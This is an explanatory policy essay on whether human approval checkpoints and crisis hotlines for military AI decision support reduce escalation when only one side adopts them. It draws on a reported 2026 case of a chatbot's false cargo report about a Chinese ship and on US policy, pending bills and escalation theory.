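# Human Checkpoints and Crisis Hotlines for Military AI When Only One Side Observes Them

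## How an automated recommendation becomes a military act

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, pick out targets and propose actions. Some of these proposals would make a crisis worse if anyone acted on them. Two safeguards are often discussed. A human checkpoint requires a named person to approve such a proposal before anyone carries it out. A crisis hotline is a standing line on which one government can tell another about an accident or malfunction, ideally before the other draws its own conclusions. Both safeguards are easiest to defend when two rivals adopt them together, and it is much less clear what they achieve when only one does.

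An episode from the spring of 2026 shows how a machine's output can set armed forces in motion, and it involves most of the ideas needed to explain how this happens.

### The Chinese cargo ship

CNN made the episode public on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The claim about the cargo was false, and a chatbot had produced it.

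US Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the document that lists a vessel's cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered that intelligence into an AI chatbot. According to the fullest retelling, Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the system combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence from government databases and got the cargo wrong. Chatbots are known to produce plausible false statements, called hallucinations.

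The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard military intelligence report, and circulated it. This seemingly clerical step may have done more damage than the original error. As Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials learned only later that AI had helped write it.

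Commanders took the report as accurate and began preparing to stop and board the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. News reports differ slightly on how many of CNN's four sources described what happened next. Ynetnews attributes the full account, with armed personnel getting ready and aircraft in the air, to all four. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) gives a narrower, more exact attribution, which is safer to rely on. It says four sources described a move to intercept, two of them described the boarding party, and two described the aircraft.

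According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, officials checked the intelligence against the original data shortly before the planned boarding and found that the data did not support the identification of the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

### What remains unknown

CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that its destination is also missing from the public record. Nobody has published the ship's name or the exact date. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system, though this may matter less than it seems, because a former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

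The whole account comes from four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and the many later articles repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. On 21 September three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspector-general investigations of this episode and of a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Their letter cites press reports, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and Perfil is right that too little is public to tell whether a boarding would have led to a clash.

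The most important unknown about safeguards is why the officials took that closer look. A rule may have required it, in which case a safeguard worked, but only after aircraft were in the air. Or someone may have happened to have a doubt and the time to act on it, in which case the same error could get through next time. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on which verification procedures anyone applied before the assessment reached the people preparing the operation.

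The limited evidence suggests luck, or at least local habit. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before operational use. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. This evidence is not conclusive, because a boarding operation may have its own legal and intelligence reviews unrelated to AI, which would be neither luck nor a safeguard designed for machine errors.

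### People in the loop, and what they were approving

The chatbot in this story was serving as a decision-support system, which is software that gathers and interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who then decides. These systems range from general chatbots to large dedicated platforms. The best-known American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts intelligence and potential targets on a shared digital map. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a speaker who had written a book about Maven called it almost "the operating system of war" and said that every US combatant command has it. Companies in other countries sell comparable products. The Chinese firm StarSee, for example, offers a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System" that integrates intelligence in support of command. Both sides of a US-China crisis could therefore plausibly be reading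 machine-made assessments at the same time.

The United States is adopting these tools quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy that aims to make AI available to roughly three million military and civilian personnel. It covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it). The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil service within five months. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight AI companies for use in classified systems. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Warren (2026) objected that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms.

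Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a symposium in Honolulu in August that faster, AI-enabled intelligence lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One, 2026). Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI tools also increase the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports fast, which raises the risk of mistakes.

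An escalatory recommendation is advice from an automated system to take a step that would raise the level or scope of a conflict. The ship case fits this definition only loosely, because the chatbot misidentified cargo but, as far as anyone has reported, never advised a boarding. Still, during a war fought partly over a nuclear program, a finding that a ship is carrying nuclear weapons components comes close to a recommendation to stop the ship, and officers treated it as grounds for doing so. A checkpoint rule that applied only when a system explicitly proposed an attack or an interception would have missed this case.

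A military system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. For example, a warship's defensive gun in automatic mode has a human on the loop, because it fires at an incoming missile by itself while a crew member watches and can switch it off.

By that definition, the ship case had humans in the loop throughout. Perfil stresses that the chatbot issued no orders and controlled no equipment. An analyst chose to circulate the finding, and US officers chose to prepare the operation. The error still put aircraft in the air because the officers did not know they were approving a machine's conclusion. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that, for AI in targeting, there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or fire on friendly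 forces.

At a checkpoint, the process must stop for a decision by a named person who is accountable for it and knows that a machine produced the advice. That person may still accept the advice without checking it enough. This tendency, called automation bias, is well documented, and officials told CNN that younger analysts who have grown used to these tools may be more inclined to trust them.

The checkpoint's position along the route also matters. In the ship case, it could have been at the analyst's desk before the report went out, at the headquarters that ordered the preparations, or just before the boarding, which is roughly where the actual review took place. An early checkpoint takes little effort per case but has to cover many routine products, nearly all of them harmless. A late one concentrates attention on the few decisions that matter most, but some of the escalation may already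 have happened by then. A Chinese commander who saw aircraft converging on the merchant ship could have reacted before any American officer reached the final checkpoint.

The pause is the time a checkpoint adds between recommendation and action. The risk of pausing depends heavily on the target. A cargo ship is slow and will probably still be within reach if reviewers need another few hours, whereas a defence against incoming missiles allows only seconds or minutes. The ship case shows a checkpoint under easy conditions, because the target is slow, the error is entirely on one's own side, and no rival force is racing to act first. It therefore does not prove that pauses carry little risk in general.

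### Before the act and after it

Suppose the review had come an hour too late and American forces had boarded the ship. Analysts of military crises classify escalation by what the people who acted knew and intended, and the boarding could fit any of three categories.

Deliberate escalation is a step that a government takes because it knows the step is escalatory. For example, Washington might board a Chinese ship to show Beijing that trade with Iran had become dangerous, and accept Beijing's anger as a consequence.

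Escalation is inadvertent when one side takes a step without expecting its rival to see it as escalatory. If the cargo really had been illicit, US officers might have regarded the boarding as ordinary wartime enforcement and expected a diplomatic protest at most, while Beijing might have seen an armed seizure of a Chinese vessel and sent warships.

Accidental escalation comes from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. The boarding that nearly happened because of a chatbot's mistake about the cargo would have been in this category. The categories can overlap, since a commander acting on a false report may also misjudge how the rival will interpret the action.

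A checkpoint comes between one side's recommendation and that same side's action, which in the ship case means between the false report and the boarding. One government controls everything between those two points, so it can install a checkpoint without asking anyone. A checkpoint is best suited to accidental escalation, provided that the person at the checkpoint goes back to the underlying data, as the officials in this case eventually did. It can also help with inadvertent escalation, but only if that person asks whether the rival will see the step the way the side taking it does. Even a perfectly accurate cargo report would not have answered that question. A checkpoint offers little against deliberate escalation beyond a chance for second thoughts, because the person who approves the step wants its effect.

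An incident channel is used later, after one side has acted but before the rival has decided what the action means. It is a standing line, with agreed contacts, for telling a rival about an accident or malfunction. A hotline is the best-known kind. If the boarding had gone ahead, a channel could not have undone it, but it could have been used to tell Beijing that the boarding was based on a mistaken report and that the boarding party was leaving. Such a message is meant to correct the rival's understanding of what happened, so that it does not respond to an accident as it would to an attack.

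For that to work, somebody must answer the call and believe the explanation. Washington and Beijing have such lines, but it is uncertain whether they would work in a crisis. Being believed may be harder than getting an answer. A government that has just escalated on purpose has every reason to call it an accident, so the other side may doubt that the caller's chatbot misread the manifest, even though that is apparently what happened in this instance. Bradley also warned in Honolulu that simple AI tools in the wrong hands are eroding military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. If he is right, evidence sent to support an explanation may be less persuasive than it once was.

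### One side or both

A checkpoint is one-sided if only one rival observes it, and shared if both have undertaken to observe it. The equipment and procedure inside a headquarters might be identical in the two cases, but a shared checkpoint adds an expectation about the other side, which is only as good as the reasons for believing it. From the outside, a strike that a person examined for ten minutes looks much like one that nobody examined.

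A crisis hotline does very little if the rival has named no contact and answers no calls, even if one government staffs it day and night and promises to use it. That government can still send an explanation and hope that somebody reads it. A human checkpoint does not depend on the rival to do its immediate job, which is to stop a bad recommendation at home.

A one-sided checkpoint looks best in a situation like the ship case, where both the error and the action it nearly caused were American. Nothing China did or failed to do would have made the late review less useful. But Chinese commanders might then learn of the boarding, consult their own decision-support system, and receive a recommendation to seize an American vessel in return. No American checkpoint would apply to that recommendation, and if the Chinese side has none, it may become an act within minutes. The American officer at the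 next checkpoint would then have to decide how long to spend reviewing a reply while the rival is already moving, and a pause that did almost no harm in the first round may do serious harm at this point.

People disagree about whether a one-sided safeguard slows escalation. Some think a checkpoint is worth having even if the rival has none, because it stops a side's own errors before they become acts that the rival feels bound to answer. Others think it favours the unchecked rival, which is faster and can use the pause to move first. Still others think only shared rules can slow a two-sided crisis, because each side is responding to the other and a checkpoint on one side leaves the rival's responses unexamined.

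## The case for a human checkpoint even if the rival has none

If a state can start a war by its own mistake, it has a reason to guard against such mistakes whether or not its rival does the same. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into a live computer in the US nuclear warning system and set off a false alarm of a Soviet attack. A Soviet promise to check its own computers would not have made the alarm less likely, and only Americans were in a position to catch it. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo was the same sort of error.

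A human checkpoint should catch some bad recommendations. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, illustrates this with the 1979 false alarm, which was caused by a training tape. A realistic training tape contains all the data that the sensors would deliver in a real attack, so an AI system that combined those data would almost certainly have reported one. Somebody had to look at something other than the sensor data to find the mistake. Even reviewers who catch only one bad recommendation in five make the state safer, provided that the delay does little harm.

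Reviewers will probably do better on questions of fact than on questions of intent. Lin considers AI less risky where people have time to review its output and can test it against a clear ground truth, and more risky where the task involves judging intent. A reviewer can look up a ship's cargo, but it is much harder to check whether a rival's fleet is leaving port to attack or to hold an exercise, and the reviewer may have little to go on except the system's own assessment.

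Escalation usually takes two participants, so a human checkpoint on one side should also slow the whole exchange, as long as the rival waits for an answer before moving again. If one side answers each move in a minute and the other takes an hour, a full round takes just over an hour, and diplomats on both sides can use that time. But a rival that is carrying out a plan, rather than replying, can take several steps during a single pause.

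The most ambitious claim is that a rival who sees restraint may return it, so a one-sided checkpoint could lead to a shared one.

Lin argues that nobody could verify an agreement to limit military AI. Satellites can observe missile silos but not what a computer is doing. Inspectors would need to see the code that is actually running, and a determined cheat could disguise its purpose. Lin therefore distinguishes the danger of a rival's AI, which agreements are unlikely to reduce, from the danger of a state's own deployments, which the state can reduce by restraining itself. If he is right, a government that waits for a verifiable agreement before adopting a human checkpoint will probably never adopt one.

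Not everyone who wants checkpoints accepts this. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) wants a human in the loop for any decision involving lethal force or escalatory action, but writes that American safeguards applied unilaterally "will mean little" if other countries race ahead without them. That may be true of the total risk of war, since the rival's unchecked systems add to it, but it is not true of a case like the 1979 alarm, where the whole error was on one side.

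### What governments have promised on their own

Several governments have committed to human control without waiting for a rival, mostly over nuclear weapons, and Lin quotes the main commitments. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." about starting or ending nuclear use. Britain promised in its defence AI strategy of June 2022 that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a working paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to keep "human control and involvement" in every step critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. None of this wording depends on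 what Russia or China does, although Presidents Biden and Xi jointly endorsed human control of nuclear use in 2024.

These are statements of policy, which a later government can replace without a vote in its legislature. Congress addressed the same point in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, but again as a statement of policy. Under that act, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

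A requirement to keep a human "in the loop" also guarantees less than it seems to, because the phrase sets no threshold for how much the person must do. DiNapoli (2026) raises this objection in *The End of the Loop* and adds that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. His example is a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and following distance. Lin describes a nuclear equivalent, in which a fully automated chain starts with satellite data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader who approves it is in the loop, but knows only what the machine has reported. Lin finds it unclear whether the existing commitments cover assessing warnings or making recommendations at all, though the word "informing" in the American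 and French texts suggests that they should.

For weapons in general, the main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

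This does not require a human in the loop for every American weapon, though people often think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the version before 2023 never used the phrase "human in the loop" and exempted cyber weapons. The current standard is similarly loose. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person can meet it by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

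The directive's stricter part requires senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an "urgent military need", and since the 2026 authorization act the department has had to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

The department can rewrite the directive that binds it. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

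Another change suggests that policy is moving toward less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. It cites adversaries' advances in AI as one reason. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well be accurate today, since the passage on AI initiating actions concerns future systems.

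The directive's biggest limitation for escalatory recommendations is that it governs only weapons, and a chatbot that misreads a cargo manifest is not a weapon. Solomon argues more generally in *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* that the directive does not fully address language models that shape targeting and escalation decisions before anyone uses lethal force.

### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026 that would put parts of this policy into law, but none of the main ones had been enacted by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its defence authorization bill for 2027 by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, while the Senate's version stalled after a procedural vote failed. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, but both bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a final text first.

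The nuclear provisions are the clearest and the narrowest. The Senate bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a separate bill in Congress, would prohibit AI only for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". A system that only advised a president to launch would not clearly violate either text.

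On lethal force, the bills mostly repeat the directive. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the Senate text, which would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That would write the directive's standard into statute. Liang notes that the Senate bill also adds some detail to the standard, including means for operators to intervene and records of how a system selected its targets.

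A few proposals come closer to covering AI recommendations. U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, covers AI used to "recommend" targets or "courses of action in support of use of force decisions". It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed. But these rules apply only to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so they would not have covered the cargo report either. The House bill would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

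Senator Gillibrand's own bill reaches furthest. Its list of high-consequence uses of AI includes intelligence support to lethal targeting and "military decision support in time-sensitive operations" (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or an under secretary of defense would have to approve each such system in writing, according to the office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026). The Coons-Reed bill, on which the Senate text is largely based, similarly requires review of AI capabilities as well as weapons (Senator Coons's office, 2026).

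But a chatbot that passes a thorough review in January could still falsely report a nuclear cargo in April, so a checkpoint has to apply to each recommendation. The clearest proposal for such a checkpoint comes from Solomon's policy memo rather than from Congress. It would require an officer at the level of lieutenant colonel or above, or a civilian equivalent, to approve a language model's output in a crisis before anyone used it operationally. A log would record the prompt, the output and a short justification.

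### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood argued in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side's restraint could lead its rival to return it. His theory is usually called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Osgood thought that the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other too much to negotiate an end to the arms race, because each would suspect a trick in any offer from the other. He therefore proposed that one of them begin showing restraint without an agreement.

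That state announces a modest step in advance and explains that it wants to reduce tension. It invites the rival to reciprocate, but carries out the step on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. It continues with further small steps for a while even if the rival stays silent. Throughout, it keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces to defend itself, so that no single step would be ruinous if the rival took advantage. If the rival does take advantage, the state resists just enough to restore the previous position. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. The nuclear reductions of 1991, which began with a unilateral American announcement, are a well-known approximation of this approach.

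A checkpoint meets many of these conditions. A government can announce the rule, put it into force on a stated date and invite its rival to adopt one too. The step is modest and doesn't require the government to give up any weapons.

Osgood also wanted each step to be unambiguous and verifiable, and a checkpoint inside a classified system does not meet that standard. Satellites can photograph a base after a state removes its missiles, but a checkpoint may be no more than a software setting and a paragraph in an order, which a rival cannot see. Lin's doubts about verifying an agreement apply equally to a unilateral announcement. A government could also drop its checkpoint secretly, and the unannounced change to American targeting doctrine gives a suspicious rival some reason to expect this.

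Legislation would help a little, because a statute is public and harder to reverse. When the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, it must send Congress an unclassified notice, so an equivalent duty for checkpoints might let outsiders learn of some exceptions. The rival would still have to trust that American officers follow the published rule. A checkpoint alone seems unlikely to persuade a distrustful government to reciprocate, so the main reason to have one is to catch America's own errors.

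### If the rival takes advantage

The main objection is that a rival may exploit the restraint. A commander who knows the other side must stop for approval can plan an attack that fits inside the pause. Osgood's method makes this easier because it requires announcing the checkpoint.

Supporters of a one-sided checkpoint can reply that it need not cover immediate self-defence. Schiff's bill contains an exemption that could serve as a model, although the bill concerns the review of weapons before they enter service rather than a pause in a crisis. It would exempt certain human-supervised systems from this review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers only the targeting of objects, not people, and does not apply where the engagement zone includes densely populated areas. Exempt systems would still have to meet the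 bill's other requirements, including having an accountable commander.

A checkpoint could use a similar boundary. A ship's crew could shoot down an incoming missile at once, but a recommendation to strike the base that launched it would need approval. The exemption should depend on the weapon's target rather than the reason for firing, because governments describe all sorts of attacks as self-defence and a decision-support system could easily learn to do the same.

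This answers the objection for attacks that defences can stop. It is less convincing when the rival's first attack could prevent a counterattack, for example by destroying satellites or command posts. In that case, shooting down the first few missiles may not be enough, and a counterattack may no longer be possible after an hour of review.

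## The case that a one-sided checkpoint favours the faster side

The best argument for speed is that a rival can plan a fast opening attack around the other side's review. If the review takes ten minutes, the rival can plan to finish in nine. The review can also hurt the side that uses it even if the rival never planned around it. If a missile battery moves before an officer approves a strike on it, the system produces a new recommendation and the officer has to start again. Against a fast enough opponent, the officer may never approve a recommendation that is still current.

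### Who argues for speed

John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot, described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) explain in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that military thinkers have long associated advantage with going through this loop faster and more skilfully than the enemy. A checkpoint slows the loop for the side that uses it.

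The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 is the bluntest official statement of the case (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth told commanders that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins". He also asked them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its users intend. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (quoted in GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

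Speed here mostly means speed of adoption. Hegseth wants new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and his memo does not propose removing human approval from strikes. But he also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. If a checkpoint existed only in department policy, somebody could plausibly ask the board to waive it.

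Chinese military writers make similar arguments about "intelligentized" warfare, their term for warfare built around AI. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, ties success in future wars to gaining a decision advantage through machine intelligence (Mayer, 2025, *Codifying intelligentized warfare*). Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, considers AI decision support more central to the Chinese concept than autonomous weapons. Many Chinese military articles argue that AI will let commanders decide faster and so win the initiative, according to NDU Press (2025). A few writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expect a battlefield "singularity", when human thought can no longer keep up with the fighting. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, thinks the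 PLA may be less reluctant than others to take humans out of the loop.

Each military also cites the other as a reason to move faster. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as a reason to speed up AI adoption.

It is less clear that China would be the unchecked side. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* notes that the PLA has published no official guidance on intelligentized warfare, so foreign analysts rely on thousands of commentaries and articles that are not doctrine. Some of that commentary is sceptical. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) cites a *PLA Daily* warning that autonomous decision-making may struggle in combat that calls for human intuition.

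An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) also questions whether speed is enough. It argues that Boyd's loop works because feedback from each action corrects the next one. A force that goes straight from an algorithm's prediction to an attack loses that correction. It will beat a slower opponent if the prediction is right, but if the prediction is wrong, it will make its mistake sooner.

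### The proposal to automate nuclear retaliation

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) takes the argument for speed furthest. In the 1950s Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. Lowther and McGiffin conclude that the United States may need an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs" a nuclear response, choosing among options the president has approved in advance.

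They filled in the details about five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system would show the president the matching response in manual mode, or authorise it itself in automatic mode. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

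A person still makes a decision, but perhaps years too early to check whether the attack is real. Requiring several algorithms to agree might not have caught the 1979 false alarm either, since all of them would have read the same training tape.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, denies that warning times have shrunk this much. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile on a long flight path, so it gives leaders more time. Its nuclear torpedo cannot reach an inland command centre. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast do threaten Washington, but they have done so for decades. O'Brien also expects an adversary to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis and to attack the sensors once fighting starts, which is when an automated system would need them most. He would rather gain time with mobile command posts or in-flight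 refuelling for the president's aircraft.

Unlike O'Brien, an Atlantic article that Reader Supported News reposted as *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* accepts that the decision window has shrunk, but it still rejects the remedy. O'Brien's stronger point is that some American missile submarines are always at sea. They could retaliate even after an attack that destroyed Washington and every missile silo, so the United States could still fire back if it did not do so within six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin list a force designed to absorb a first strike as one of their alternatives, though they stress that relying on it would mean many American deaths and possibly the loss of the national leadership.

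### Schelling's model of mutual fear

A pause could make war more likely even if neither side wants war. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the underlying logic in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980).

Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so may shoot first. The householder can work this out, which is a reason to shoot before the burglar does, and the burglar can work that out too. A temptation to shoot that was at first too small to act on seems to grow with each round of this reasoning.

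Schelling then assigns each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for attacking a rival who waits, −0.5 for being attacked while waiting, and 0 if both attack at once. The table adds a pause on one side, using two illustrative figures that are not Schelling's. Each cell lists the slower side's payoff first.

| | Faster side waits | Faster side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower side waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 without a pause; −1.5, 0.8 with one |
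| **Slower side attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The pause changes only the top right cell. A side that must stop for approval loses more if its rival strikes first, because it answers late, and the rival gains more for the same reason. (This assumes that the pause delays replies but not an attack that the slower side has already approved.)

Let *p* be the slower side's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack. Without a pause, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *p*), so waiting is better as long as *p* is below 50%. With the pause, waiting is worth (1 − *p*) − 1.5*p*, and the threshold drops to 25%. If the slower side puts the risk at 30%, adopting the pause leads it to strike first instead of waiting, even though its rival has become no more hostile. The faster side's threshold also drops, from 50% to about 29%, because it now gains more from a first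 strike.

Schelling found that the spiral of "he thinks I think" does not happen between players who calculate and who know the basic risk on each side. If both risks are below the threshold, each player can see that the other has no reason to strike. If either is above it, both attack at once. Fear does build gradually between players who react out of nervousness or depend on imperfect warning systems. A state that feels threatened will accept weaker evidence of an attack, so it misses fewer real attacks but has more false alarms, any of which could lead it to "retaliate" by mistake. That makes its rival less safe, so the rival accepts weaker evidence too. Decision-support systems that read ambiguous data seem closer to this case than to players who calculate from known risks.

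The model also contains two arguments for a one-sided checkpoint, which people who cite it to argue for speed tend to leave out. The first is that Schelling's basic risk includes the chance of an attack launched by mistake, which a checkpoint should lower. If the slower side's risk of attacking falls from 30% to 10%, the faster side does better by waiting, even with the pause in place. The slower side's own fear doesn't change, though, because it depends on its rival.

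A side can also gain by visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, even if its rival gives nothing in return. In one of Schelling's examples, a player faces a rival with a 60% chance of attacking irrationally. Striking first is worth 0.2 to this player and waiting only 0.1, so it strikes, and the rival, expecting this, strikes too. If the player could not achieve surprise, striking first would be worth nothing, so it would wait, and the rival would know this. A pause could therefore calm both sides if it delayed a first strike, but could frighten the side that adopted it if it delayed defence.

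### Why the slower side may escalate first

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) raises concerns about the slower side as well as the faster one, warning that "fear of losing quickly" could push a country towards nuclear escalation. A government that is losing at an ordinary pace can see defeat coming and try to negotiate. If the fighting moves faster than its officers can follow, it may not realise it is losing until it can no longer respond, so it has a reason to act drastically while it still can. It might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders launch on their own authority, or plan to strike first.

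A human checkpoint would not prevent this, because the person approving would share the fear. An officer who expects the next approval to come too late may approve too much now. A government could also adopt a checkpoint in peacetime and drop it during a crisis, leaving its forces to work under rules they had never practised.

Horowitz and colleagues also argue that automation can buy leaders time, and their examples include Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand". By most accounts, its sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one and the system could not reach the General Staff, it would wait somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Former Soviet officers said its purpose was to reassure their own leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would happen anyway did not have to launch on an ambiguous warning.

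In another example, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other after the Cold War. Each could reportedly restore the old targets in about ten seconds, which probably made its leaders more comfortable with the change. A state with a checkpoint could also use speed to make restraint easier to accept, by having AI sort sensor data and transmit orders faster and giving the reviewer the minutes saved.

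Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, doubts that leaders would keep those minutes, because the same tools speed up the fighting. That seems right if both sides have the tools. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that automation that speeds up a side's actions might be beneficial when only one side has it and harmful when both react at machine speed. A one-sided checkpoint at least avoids having both sides react at that speed.

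### Which decisions depend on minutes

All of this assumes that minutes matter, and for many military decisions they don't. The times below are rough estimates.

| Decision | Time available | When a person could approve |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down an incoming missile or drone swarm | Seconds to minutes | Beforehand, by setting what the defences may fire at |
| Blocking an intruder in one's own network | Seconds or less | Beforehand |
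| Breaking into the rival's network in reply | Usually hours or more | Before the operation |
| Hitting a mobile missile launcher before it fires or hides | Minutes | Barely, if at all |
| Boarding a merchant ship | Hours | Before the boarding party leaves |
| Finding and attacking a submarine | Hours or days | During the hunt |
| Nuclear retaliation | Minutes if one's forces may not survive, otherwise hours or more | After confirming the attack |
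| Mobilising an army | Days or weeks | At several stages |

The people who favour speed are right about missile defence, where a hurried approval may not be worth having. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Horowitz and colleagues note that people had final authority to fire both times and trusted an incorrect signal. Approving the rules in advance probably does more good than asking someone to confirm each shot.

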